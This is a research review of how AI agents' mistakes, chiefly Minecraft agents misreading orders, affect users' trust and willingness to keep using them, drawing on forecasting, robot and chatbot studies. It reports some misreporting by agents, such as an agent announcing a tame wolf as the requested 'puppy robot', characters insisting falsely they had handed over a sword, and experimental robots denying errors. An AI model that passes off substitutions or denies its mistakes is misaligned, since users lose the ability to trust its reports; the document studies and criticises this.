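Choosing the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions. But those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had seen neither forecaster's results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. People were more forgiving of themselves. Confidence in their own predictions averaged 2.70 among those who had seen no results and 2.47 among those who had seen only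 their own, a gap that could be due to chance.

Pride doesn't fully explain this, because the effect also appeared when people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's. It appeared again in two online experiments where people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, even though people's errors were about twice as large as the model's.

The size of the effect varied widely. Calculated from the published test results, the correlation between having seen both forecasters and rejecting the model was 0.38 in the business-school experiment and 0.15 in the larger airline experiment, which had 1,036 participants. Among the airline participants who thought the model would make more perfect predictions than they would, 63% bet on the model if they had not seen it err, compared with 55% if they had seen it make ten imperfect predictions.

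The airline experiment also shows that trust can become better calibrated while reliance gets worse. People who hadn't seen the model's results expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right. Those who had seen them expected 15, closer to the true figure of 6. Their lower opinion of the model was justified, but acting on it cost them money because their own predictions were even worse.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments that seem to show the opposite, since people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two sets of results are compatible if people start with high expectations of machines and lose them through experience. In all four experiments where Dietvorst and colleagues tested people with no experience of either forecaster, they had more confidence in the model than in the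 human.

The forecasting experiments probably overstate how quickly a player would abandon an agent, because people had to accept or reject all of the model's predictions in advance and couldn't correct a bad one. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A Minecraft player can usually make larger corrections, such as moving a misplaced pool.

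The experiments also had no group that saw a perfect model. They compared watching an imperfect model with watching nothing, so they can't show how much worse five errors are than one. Knowing that may be more useful to an agent's developer, since every agent makes some mistakes.

### Trust from one moment to the next

A user's trust can fall and recover several times during one session. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) argued in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* that researchers miss these changes when they measure trust only at the end. A final questionnaire is less sensitive to inertia, the tendency of trust to lag behind events. It is also subject to a memory bias, because people give more weight to the beginning and end of a session than to the middle.

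A player might rate their trust in an agent at 8 out of 10, lower it to 3 when the agent digs up the flower bed, and raise it to 7 after half an hour of good work. A questionnaire at the end would record almost no loss of trust, even if the error had led the player to spend 20 minutes of that half hour digging by hand because they didn't trust the agent.

In an earlier experiment, *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, some of the same researchers (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012) placed periods of poor reliability at different points in a session with a robot. The drops affected people's trust and also their reliance on the robot, changing how often and when they switched between its levels of autonomy. Switching let people take back some control without giving up on the robot altogether.

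In the same experiment, people tied their trust more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance, which suggests that each error may not reduce trust by a predictable amount. A player who thinks "I should have said which side" after seeing a misplaced pool may lose less trust in the agent than one who thinks the order was clear. According to a project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, the wider project found that people trusted a robot more when they were less aware of the situation around it, perhaps because they noticed fewer of its problems.

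*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) tracked trust more closely still, in an experiment where 75 people looked at a series of images and then tried to recognise them over 40 trials with the help of an automated aid. The paper reports that the aid's failures changed people's trust more than its successes did.

A simple model shows why this imbalance would matter for an agent. Suppose each success raises trust by $u$, each failure lowers it by $d$, and the agent succeeds in a share $a$ of its tasks. Trust rises over time only if

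$$a\,u > (1-a)\,d, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad a > \frac{d}{u+d}.$$

If a failure counts three times as much as a success, the agent needs to be right at least 75% of the time to keep trust from falling. If it counts nine times as much, the threshold rises to 90%. These figures are only illustrations, since real trust presumably doesn't move in equal steps and the experiment was about recognising pictures. But they show how an agent that gets most orders right could still lose its users' trust.

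In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette and Wagner (2015) had robots guide people through a navigation task that involved some risk, and found a significant loss of trust after a single failure. An agent that misreads its first order may therefore have little chance to regain the player's trust if the player has something at stake.

There is also some evidence about behaviour. In an experiment by Morales, Carter and colleagues (*Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots*), people helped a robot about 81% of the time, but only about 60% of the time if it had earlier failed in a damaging or threatening way. The drop was substantial, but most people still helped, and the failures were much more alarming than a pool in the wrong place.

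Most of this research considers one failure at a time, but a player may see a dozen in an evening. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) studied repeated failures during work with a robot and found that both the type and the order of failures shaped people's views of the robot. A single value of $\ell$ is therefore a simplification. The third misplaced pool may matter more than the first, especially if the agent makes the same mistake each time.

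### Harder tasks in Minecraft

The request for a pool in front of the house came from an experiment with 30 players. Sun and colleagues had each player complete six tasks by giving orders in ordinary language to an agent built on GPT-4-turbo, and six by typing exact commands. Half the tasks in each set were simple, such as placing a block or changing the weather, and half were complex, such as building a small structure. Players rated their experience and the interface's usability after each task. At the end, they ranked the four combinations of interface and difficulty on several questions. The table shows the average rankings, from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest).

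| Interface and tasks | Game experience | Usability | Rank for control | Rank for overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, simple | 3.52 | 3.12 | 2.70 | 2.80 |
| Language, complex | 3.20 | 2.58 | 3.00 | 3.27 |
| Commands, simple | 3.07 | 2.58 | 2.17 | 1.97 |
| Commands, complex | 2.93 | 2.47 | 2.13 | 1.97 |

The language interface's usability fell from 3.12 to 2.58 as the tasks became complex. The change for commands was much smaller and could easily be due to chance. Players' comments suggest that misreadings were part of the reason for the language interface's decline. One wrote, "It didn't work the way I asked it to." Another noted that performance suffered when orders were broad and hard to grasp. Players asked for a redo function and for clarification prompts when the agent misinterpreted an order. They also wanted to see how the agent used the details they had given.

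Yet players preferred the language interface, and they ranked it highest for complex tasks, where its usability had dropped. They even ranked it above commands for control. They described commands as precise and reliable, but also "restricted and boring". One beginner preferred ordinary language because it required no knowledge of the game's commands. These players seem to have tolerated errors because the interface let them ask for things they would otherwise have struggled to specify.

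Some of the drop in usability scores probably came from waiting rather than from errors. In the command interface, even a castle takes only one line, which gives its position and size, so a complex command is not much harder to type than a simple one. But the language agent had to turn the same request into many steps. Sun and colleagues also report noticeable delays, and players often had to repeat their requests.

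The delays also make the players' behaviour hard to interpret. With the language interface, they issued 12.3 commands per session and their sessions lasted about 15 minutes, compared with 8.7 commands and 13 minutes with typed commands. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign of greater engagement, but it could equally mean that players had to repeat orders that hadn't worked.

Sun and colleagues name trust as a concern at the start of their paper, but they measured experience and usability instead, and they did not vary the agent's errors. Their results show that players can prefer an interface that sometimes misreads them, but not whether the misreadings reduced players' trust or how many more errors it would have taken to change their preference.

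One error may even have pleased the player. When a player asked for a "puppy robot", which Minecraft doesn't have, the agent created a tame wolf, named it "Puppy Robot" and said the puppy robot was ready. Sun and colleagues call this a constructive hallucination because it offered a close alternative and kept the player engaged.

Substituting a wolf is a reasonable and harmless response to an order that the agent can't carry out literally. The announcement is harder to defend because it presented the wolf as what the player had asked for. The agent checked its work only for valid coordinates, valid block codes and unfilled placeholders, so the check could not detect the substitution. Sun and colleagues don't report what the player thought of the wolf. A player who wanted a pet might be delighted, but one who wanted a machine might wonder what else the agent had replaced without saying so.

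### Would players come back?

In an early study, Microsoft researchers asked players directly whether they would return. For *Collaborative Quest Completion with LLM-driven Non-Player Characters in Minecraft*, Rao, Xu and colleagues (2024) recruited 28 company employees, all experienced players, to play a short adventure with two characters run by GPT-4. A healer called Elena asked the player to rescue her friend Alaric from a floating island. Alaric then asked the player to recover a sword guarded by zombies. Both characters could talk, walk and mine, but neither could see the screen.

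The characters made many errors. After monsters had pushed Alaric away from his starting point, he told a player that he was right next to them. He invented a tree with vines to climb when asked for directions to the island. When the game announced that a spider had killed Elena, she replied that this must be a mistake. Alaric also claimed twice that he had handed over a sword that the player could see in his hand.

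Of the 28 players, 24 gathered building materials, 18 built a path to the island, 13 found Alaric, and 7 finished the quest within the half hour allowed. Still, 65% of those who answered said they would play again, 88% said they had fun, and 53% preferred the experience to their usual Minecraft play. These answers count against the view that errors reliably drive users away.

None of the three percentages corresponds to a whole number of players out of 28, so some players presumably skipped questions. If the most frustrated players didn't answer, the 65% is too high. The participants were also volunteers who played during working hours, and the novelty of talking to a game character in 2024 may have made up for many of the errors.

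Rao and colleagues attribute most of the dropouts on the way to the island to a lack of time, skill or enthusiasm, but some players gave up after Elena helped them less than they had hoped. Others complained that the characters were "adamantly incorrect at times". These comments are the study's most direct evidence that errors drive players away, though the researchers don't say how many players left for this reason. Players also said that the characters' admissions of failure encouraged them to keep interacting, so an error's effect depends partly on what the agent says next.

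A more recent paper, *Improving the Efficiency of Collaboration Between Humans and Embodied AI Agents* (*Applied Sciences*, 2026), compared two agents that differed in how well they followed instructions. Thirty players collected nine items, such as a bed and a furnace, with the help of each agent in turn. One agent reacted to each message without a long-term plan. The other drew up a plan, revised it when the player objected, and kept only short summaries of finished tasks in its memory.

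The reactive agent sometimes kept following an old order. One player told it to make a furnace, and it replied that it needed more coal for torches. The player told it to stop making torches, and it offered to mine coal instead. When the player finally told it to stop working and come over, it agreed but said it first had to make planks.

Players rated the reactive agent 3.50 on average for understanding and following instructions, and the planning agent 4.57. They were also significantly more willing to work with the planning agent again. This result comes closer than any other in the three Minecraft studies to linking misread instructions with players' willingness to continue, and it supports the view that errors drive users away.

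The link is still indirect, because the researchers compared two complete agents and did not control how many errors each one made. The planning agent also explained its plans, used an additional language model, and finished the mission about 97 seconds sooner on average. Any of these could have made players want to use it again. The researchers inspected five sessions with each agent and found this kind of confusion in four sessions with the reactive agent and one with the planning agent. With so few sessions, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five.

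Frustration fell from 2.93 with the reactive agent to 2.37 with the planning agent. The paper calls this a reduction of about 20%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper also describes the planning agent as a trustworthy partner, but the study's questionnaires covered workload, usability and satisfaction with the collaboration, and included no established measure of trust.

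### The missing experiment

None of the three Minecraft studies deliberately varied an agent's errors and then measured whether players wanted to continue. A direct test would use one agent and make it misread a random selection of orders. After each result, the player could give the next order to the agent or do the work by hand. The chance that an error drives the player away would then be approximately

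$$\ell \approx P(\text{stops using the agent} \mid \text{misreading}) - P(\text{stops using the agent} \mid \text{correct result}).$$

The second term is subtracted because players also stop for reasons other than errors, such as boredom or wanting to dig. Suppose 6% of players stop after a misreading and 4% stop after a correct result. Then $\ell$ is 2%, and attributing every departure after a misreading to the error would give 6%, three times too high.

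*Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) already uses part of this design. People command a robot arm that sorts supplies aboard a simulated space station. The robot's performance changes from trial to trial, and people can adjust a slider at any time to show how much they trust it. Adding the option to take over the sorting would let researchers compare each change in trust with what the person does next.

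### Wrong advice in shops and travel plans

In studying online shopping, researchers have varied an AI system's errors and asked people whether they would keep using it. Nordqvist (2026), in *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust*, reports on an August 2026 study led by Sayyed Khawar Abbas of Corvinus University of Budapest. The researchers interviewed 25 consumers who had met wrong AI advice while shopping, then surveyed 590 people in 15 European countries. Each survey respondent read a short scenario in which a shopping assistant recommended a product, either accurately or with invented information.

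People who read the invented version scored much higher on a measure of violated expectations (4.48 compared with 2.18). A notice about the system, which some people saw, did not significantly reduce this reaction. People who felt more let down reported more checking and doubting of the assistant. Those who reported more doubt also rated the assistant as less competent and adjusted their trust more. People who adjusted their trust more were less inclined to keep using the assistant or buy the product, and more inclined to criticise it to others.

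The researchers used *mediation analysis*, which separates an effect into the part that runs through an intermediate step and the part that doesn't. With one intermediate step, the total effect of an error on the intention to continue is

$$\text{total} = c' + ab,$$

where $a$ is the error's effect on trust, $b$ is the change in intention that goes with a change in trust, and $c'$ is whatever effect remains. In the shopping study, $c'$ was not significant. This doesn't mean that errors were harmless, because an error that lowers trust still affects intentions through $ab$. It suggests that people who kept their trust after a wrong answer would also have kept using the assistant.

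*AI hallucinations in tourism* reports a similar pattern from an experiment with 1,004 people and AI-written travel itineraries. Invented details made an itinerary seem less accurate. People who found it less accurate also found it less useful and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. Again, the invented details had no significant direct effect on people's intention to follow the itinerary.

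The evidence for the later links in these chains is weaker than the evidence for the first. The shopping researchers decided who read the wrong answer, so the error clearly caused the disappointment. But they did not control how much trust each person lost. Whatever scenario they read, people who like AI may report both more trust and more willingness to continue. This would make $b$ look larger than it is.

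A long chain can also turn a strong reaction into a weak one. The shopping error raised the sense of violated expectations by 2.3 points. If each of three further steps passed on half of the change (an invented figure), the intention to continue would fall by only about 0.3 points. A large gap in disappointment therefore doesn't necessarily mean that many people would leave.

Participants in the shopping experiment read about an error and said what they would do. None of them used a real assistant or lost any money, and what people say they would do often differs from what they do. The sample was also self-selected. The study is therefore better evidence that a wrong answer makes people think less of an assistant than that it makes them stop using it.

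Whether a user leaves probably depends as much on the alternatives as on the error. A shopper who doubts an assistant can close it and read the product page, and the participants who rejected the forecasting model only had to choose their own predictions. For the players Sun and colleagues studied, the alternative was typing coordinates, which most of them liked less than an agent that sometimes misread their instructions. A player who enjoys digging might give up on an agent after one misplaced pool, while a beginner who doesn't know the commands might put up with several.

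## The view that users overlook or forgive errors

An error can drive a user away only if the user notices it and minds. People who hold the opposing view argue that users do both less often than the forecasting and shopping experiments suggest. Users miss many errors, notice others and carry on, and sometimes like a machine better for its mistakes, as the player who received a tame wolf instead of a "puppy robot" may have done. If they are right, developers should worry less about losing users and more about users who trust an agent too much.

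Overlooking and forgiving are different things, though they can look the same from outside. Suppose users notice a share $v$ of an agent's errors, and a noticed error makes them leave with probability $m$. The chance that an error drives a user away is then

$$\ell = v\,m.$$

If users notice every error and leave after one in 50, $\ell$ is 2%. It is also 2% if they notice one error in five and leave after one in ten of those, but then four out of five errors stay in their worlds unnoticed.

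### Plans that look right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can tell sound plans from flawed ones written by a language model. The agent, built on GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a numbered plan for an everyday task, then turned each main step into one action in simulated software. Each of the 248 online participants worked through six tasks in random order, three with correct initial plans and three with flawed ones.

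The researchers divided participants into four groups of 60 to 64. One group could edit the plans. Another could approve, correct or replace each action as the agent carried out the plan. A third could do both, and the last could do neither. Participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and later whether they trusted its execution. The researchers counted trust in a plan as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan rated 5 out of 5 or distrusted a lower-rated one.

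The table shows the results for the group that could only watch.

| Task | Plan's rating, out of 5 | People who trusted the plan | Runs that ended correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of these people trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the correct ones, so their trust barely depended on the plan's quality. Across all four groups, only 3% to 27% of people had calibrated trust in each flawed plan, compared with 75% to 97% for each correct plan.

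The currency task is the clearest case. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both into one step. Since the software carried out only one action per step, it missed one of the transactions every time. The tutorial had explained this rule, yet almost nine in ten people trusted the plan.

The other scores are harder to interpret, because the researchers asked participants about the outcome but compared their answers with the plan's rating. They therefore counted people who trusted the credit-card plan as miscalibrated, although it worked 78% of the time, and those who trusted the Japan plan as calibrated, although the agent usually then chose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

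Seeing the result helped people judge the currency task. In the group that could only watch, 89% trusted the agent's plan. After the agent had finished, 52% trusted the execution, even though the job was only half done.

Giving people more control did not improve their judgement. Average calibration was about 50% for plans and 65% for execution in every group, even though 104 of the 121 people who could edit plans changed at least one. Their edits raised success on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but they also made good plans worse. Among people who had no control over the actions, those who could edit the alarm plan succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 95% for those who couldn't.

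Control over the actions was more useful. It raised success on the Japan trip from 6% to 23% when people could not edit the plan, because some of them noticed the wrong itinerary and changed it. Across all six tasks, however, people with both kinds of control succeeded 56% of the time on average, compared with 54% for people with neither. Taking part also increased people's mental workload and lowered their confidence.

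He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people because they were plausible. The plans had a clear structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant said they had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". The explanation is reasonable, but the researchers did not vary how plausible the plans looked. Showing people the same flawed plan as rough notes and as neat numbered steps would test this explanation directly.

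The stakes were also low. The agent handled no real money, and each good plan or correct result earned a bonus of only five pence. People might read more carefully if an agent were about to spend their savings.

Approving a written plan may do little to protect a player who wants a pool from a misreading. The plan "Dig a five-by-five pool in front of the house" reads the same whichever side of the house the agent treats as the front.

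### Failures without complaints

Potts and Sudhof (2026) report in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* that most chatbot users don't say so when something goes wrong. They used WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In their first analysis, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled 168,563 English conversations with terms such as "false confidence" or "user abandonment". It classified 29,640 of them as failing to meet the user's goal.

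The researchers counted a failure as visible if the labels included an overt sign of trouble from the user, such as a correction or a complaint, and as invisible otherwise. Of the failures, 23,058, or 78%, were invisible. In a revised analysis of 100,000 conversations, with labels from several models, the figure was 79%.

A user who doesn't complain hasn't necessarily overlooked the failure, though. In the first sample, 63.5% of conversations contained only one user message, so those users had no later message in which to complain. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 55% in the first analysis and 50% in the revised one.

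Invisible failures also include cases where a user gives up without saying so. The researchers call this "the walkaway", and it was the most common type in the revised analysis. Some of the 79% may therefore be people who left because of an error, which would support the opposite view.

The labels are also uncertain. In a check of the revised method, agreement on which failures were invisible reached a kappa of 0.83 for judgements based on the labels, but only 0.46 for those based on the conversation alone. A model that reads the conversation afterwards has to infer what the user wanted, and it may mark a failure where the user was content.

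Potts and Sudhof tested whether newer models fail in the same way by giving 2,000 of the original opening messages to four of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10% for the newer models, and most of the remaining failures were again invisible. The drop is encouraging, but the finding about invisible failures is not evidence of how users react, because the users who wrote the messages never saw the new replies.

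Errors are often easier to spot in a game than in a chat because the player can see the result. A chat user has to know the facts or look them up to catch an invented one, while a player can glance at the garden and see that the pool is on the wrong side. Among the ten most common subjects in the conversations, software development had the strongest association with visible failures, probably because its users can check the code and recognise mistakes. Minecraft players can similarly check what has been built.

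But players don't look at everything, so they may not notice that the pool is a block too shallow, or that the agent took the stone for its edge from a wall behind the house. The 50% figure is probably too high for blocks the agent places in front of the player and may be too low for work it does out of sight.

### Following a robot that has just failed

Experiments with robots show that people can think less of a machine after an error and still do what it tells them. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) had people interact with a home companion robot that behaved either correctly or faultily and then made unusual requests. People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but its faults did not seem to have much influence on whether they complied. Compliance did depend on the type of request, including whether its effects could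 be undone.

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a staged fire. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led volunteers one at a time to a conference room. For some volunteers, a hidden operator first made the robot enter the wrong room and circle twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the conference room door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had come in by.

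All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just watched it make mistakes. Another 16 took part in smaller trials where the robot failed in other ways, such as when it stopped moving and an experimenter said it was broken. R&D World reports that 37 of the 42 people followed the robot, two waited beside it for instructions and three left by the marked exit.

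These people may not have forgiven the robot, or even trusted it much. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers also considered that the volunteers, mostly students, may have guessed that they were in no danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to finish the study. People also follow evacuation robots that have made no error. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), a smoke alarm surprised people during another experiment, and 95% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit.

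The same research group got a very different result with a computer game. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) asked people online to find their way out of a virtual maze, with or without a robot guide. A good guide went straight to the exit, while a bad one either wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it or stopped in the wrong corner. People then chose whether to use the robot again in a second maze.

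In one version, players could lose a $1 bonus if they were slow. In the other, they had 60 seconds to "survive" an emergency. The table covers the 90 people in each version who used the robot in the first maze, and gives changes in percentage points.

| | Bonus | Simulated emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Reported trust after a bad guide | down 53 | down 53 |
| Reported trust after a good guide | down 4 | up 3 |
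| Use after a bad guide | down 30 | down 50 |
| Use after a good guide | down 17 | down 3 |
| Extra fall in use after a bad guide | 13 | 47 |

The last row is an estimate of $\ell$. Reported trust fell by the same amount in both versions, but the robot lost far more users after guiding badly in the emergency version. In the bonus version, the 13-point difference could easily be due to chance.

The players' comments help explain why 42 of the 60 people with a bad robot guide in the bonus version used it again. Fifteen were curious, nine thought it was better than searching alone, and six expected it to do better next time. Another six hadn't realised it had performed badly. Only this last group overlooked the error, and only the six who expected an improvement came close to forgiving it. The rest had reasons to use a robot they didn't necessarily trust.

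Participants had more trouble noticing errors in the pilot studies. Some followed a robot for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except the place where the exit was. Others watched a robot bump repeatedly into a wall and didn't understand that it had failed. The researchers dropped these failures from the main experiments because people took too long to recognise them or didn't recognise them at all. This was sensible for a study of how people respond to failure, but it means the results apply to errors chosen for being noticeable.

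### Liking a robot that makes mistakes

In *To err is robot*, Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues (2017) studied how people rate and react to a robot that they had deliberately programmed to make mistakes. People liked it significantly better than one that made no mistakes, according to a later workshop report, *Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots*. The report also describes an earlier analysis of 201 videos, which found that people often smiled in the 578 situations where a robot made an error.

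In The Statesman's *Humans like faulty robots more than flawless ones*, Mirnig links this preference to the "pratfall effect", in which making a mistake makes a person more attractive. But people can like a robot without relying on it. A smile can also express embarrassment or surprise, so it is weak evidence that someone has forgiven the error.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate noticing errors from leaving because of them. The forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, like the maze, mainly measure $m$, what people do about errors they have seen, because the model's errors were hard to miss. *Plan-Then-Execute* mainly measures $v$, whether people notice errors, because they had to find the flaws themselves. Users can rarely notice errors (low $v$) and still tend to leave when they do (high $m$), in which case they would stay only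 until they looked closely.

To forgive an error, the user also has to see the result as one. *Should robots display what they hear?* points out that people may treat a robot's technical error as entirely appropriate behaviour. If the agent misunderstands "in front of" when placing the pool but the player likes where it ends up, the player would have nothing to forgive, even though a researcher would count a misreading.

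The stakes also affect whether people forgive errors, but not consistently. Raising the stakes in the maze from a dollar to simulated survival made people much less willing to give a bad guide a second chance. Yet in the staged fire, where the danger looked more real, everyone in the main experiment followed the robot. One possible reason is that the robot had made its earlier mistakes while leading people to a meeting room, which they may have seen as a different job, whereas the guide in the maze had failed at the same task they were about to repeat. The researchers found that people decided not to follow the robot only when it made errors during the emergency itself, and even then some went towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

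Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, warns against assuming that results from laboratories and simulations will hold in real emergencies. For agents in games, the maze is probably the better guide, since players meet them in a virtual world. Players are also unlikely to obey an agent out of fear or politeness, as someone in a smoky corridor might.

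*Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018), a review of 52 studies, rates a failure's severity by its effect on the robot's functioning and on people's future acceptance of the robot. Digging up the flower bed is trivial by the first measure, because the agent still works perfectly, but it could be severe by the second if the user no longer wants to use the agent. The review also found that almost all the research concerned technical failures, so it offers little direct evidence about misread instructions.

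Wagner, one of the researchers behind the staged fire, said that people seem to believe robots "know more about the world than they really do". Someone who believes this has little reason to check a robot's work, but will be more disappointed when an error becomes obvious. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, people with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the execution had succeeded (correlation −0.20). The paper suggests that trust may fall sharply once users discover a convincing mistake, but did not test this. A player could therefore overlook errors for weeks and then leave after noticing one.

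Whether errors appear to drive users away also depends on whether researchers measure attitudes or behaviour. In the companion-robot experiment and the bonus version of the maze, people's ratings fell but their behaviour changed little. *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* (2026) cites earlier research linking failures to lower trust and less willingness to use a robot again, but that willingness may not predict use when the alternative is slow or tedious.

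### An experiment that could separate them

The experiment proposed earlier, in which an agent misreads randomly chosen orders, would measure $\ell$ but couldn't show whether players who stayed had overlooked or forgiven the errors. To find out, researchers could make some misreadings obvious, such as a pool on the wrong side of the house, and others hard to see, such as a pool one block too shallow. Half the players could work in a new test world and half in a copy of a world they had spent months building. The researchers could also tell half of each group that the agent misreads one order in five and tell the rest nothing.

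As before, the researchers would record whether players kept using the agent. They would ask about trust only occasionally, because a question such as "Is this what you wanted?" would prompt players to inspect the result. Complaints and repairs would show some of the errors players had noticed, and a tour of the buildings at the end would help identify the rest.

During the tour, the researchers would point out every error and then offer another hour with the agent. Players who had missed the errors and now declined would have kept using the agent only because they overlooked them. Players who had noticed the errors and still accepted might have forgiven them, or might prefer a flawed agent to digging by hand. To tell these two explanations apart, the researchers could offer some players a second agent that was just as convenient but had no history of mistakes.

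If 4% of players stop after a correct result and 6% after a misreading, the experiment would need about 1,900 orders of each kind to detect the difference reliably, even if every order were independent. The Minecraft studies had about 30 players each, so they could easily have missed an effect of that size.

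## What restores trust after an error

If a player notices that the pool is on the wrong side of the house but hasn't given up on the agent, the agent can apologise, explain what went wrong, promise to do better, or move the pool. It can also ask a question before the next job to avoid repeating the mistake.

Apologies, explanations and promises mainly change what the player thinks of the agent. Moving the pool repairs the damage, and asking a good question makes the next error less likely. Much of the research is about what a robot should say, presumably because experimenters can change a robot's words more easily than its competence.

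### Apologies, explanations and promises

Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having the Right Attitude*, tested several messages in a virtual warehouse. A robot picked ten boxes, and a person checked each serial number against a screen. The robot picked the wrong box three times, and after each mistake it either stayed silent or gave one of four messages:

- an apology: "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time"
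- an explanation: "I see, that was the wrong serial number"
- a promise: "I'll do better next time and get the right box"
- a denial, which claimed that the box was correct and something else must have gone wrong.

*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) reports that, in an experiment with 100 participants, the messages significantly affected trust only after the second mistake.

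The University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore!* (2023) describes a larger experiment, with 240 participants, in which no message fully repaired the robot's perceived trustworthiness after three mistakes. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, and denials worked worst. Esterwood notes that the researchers measured trustworthiness only once, so they can't tell how it changed from one mistake to the next.

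A robot that picks the wrong box three times in ten doesn't deserve full trust, so it is more useful to measure how much better a message works than silence. Esterwood and Robert combined 22 studies with 3,763 participants to do this. Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* that apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood called the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

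Attempts to repair trust can have a small effect on average but larger effects in particular cases. Esterwood and Robert earlier reviewed seven studies of robots' apologies. Three found that apologies repaired trust, three found no effect, and one found that they made matters worse. In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), which measured trust partly through people's behaviour in a game, justifying the mistake, promising to improve and even denying the mistake all helped restore trust. But *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that denials made people more uncomfortable than apologies did.

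The listener's beliefs about the robot may explain some of this variation. In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) ran the warehouse task with 400people, after asking how far they thought the robot could have experiences such as emotions. The more people believed this, the better an apology worked. Each extra point on the belief scale was associated with a change in trust that was 0.44 points more favourable after an apology and 0.15 points more favourable after silence. The belief made no difference to how well promises worked. The paper reports that denials also worked better among people who held the belief more strongly, but the result for denials did not differ reliably from the result for silence.

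Tabatabaei and colleagues cite one experiment in which a promise raised trust more than an explanation did, but another in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing. A language-model agent may be especially likely to break a promise. If it tells a player that it will always use the side with the front door, but its software doesn't save that rule, the agent won't have the rule in the next session.

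These experiments used single sentences, but real apologies can contain much more. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible parts: regret, an explanation, acceptance of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise and a request for forgiveness. Language models can easily produce all six, but there is little evidence on whether that helps. Hill, Owen and Hough (2026), in *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes*, gave the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 instructions for responding to errors, and its scores rose from 48.9% to 76.7%. However, the graders were also language models, and those scoring the instructed replies had apparently seen the instructions. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether the replies would restore anyone's trust.

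### Putting the mistake right

In an experiment on repeated robot failures, Tabatabaei and colleagues compared a vague apology with a specific one followed by a repair. Each of the 54 participants worked with a robot arm on six tangram puzzles, fitting flat shapes into an outline. In three of the puzzles, the robot made a planned error. It froze for 15 seconds, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or failed to grip a piece.

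The robot then reacted in one of three ways. It carried on as if nothing had happened; it said something might have gone wrong, apologised and invited the person to fix any problem; or it named the fault, apologised and corrected any misplaced or missing piece itself.

Average trust fell from 6.66 out of 7 before any failure to 5.69 after the first. When the robot had misplaced or failed to grip a piece, a vague apology and a specific apology with a repair both led to higher trust than silence, but the specific one was not significantly more effective. After the robot froze, its reaction made no significant difference to trust, perhaps because the delay was over and there was nothing left to fix.

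The robot knew when to say "something might have gone wrong" only because the researchers had planned the errors. An agent that has misread an order usually gets no such cue, so it can't count on giving that warning and leaving the repair to the user. If it gave the warning after every job, the player would soon ignore it.

Other research is more favourable to repairs. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) found that compensation was the most effective response to repeated violations of trust and made people more willing to work with the robot again. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study in which robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking permission restored more trust than robots that waited for approval. Correcting without asking makes sense when the right result is obvious, as with a puzzle piece, but an agent that still doesn't know which side of the house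 the player meant could dig a second hole in the wrong place.

### When a robot declines to help

Sometimes an agent understands an order but doesn't carry it out. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, studied this in a firefighting game. The player searched a burning building with a robot teammate, which followed its own route when the player didn't need it. The player could put out some fires alone but needed the robot's help with others. A short training session beforehand showed what the robot could do.

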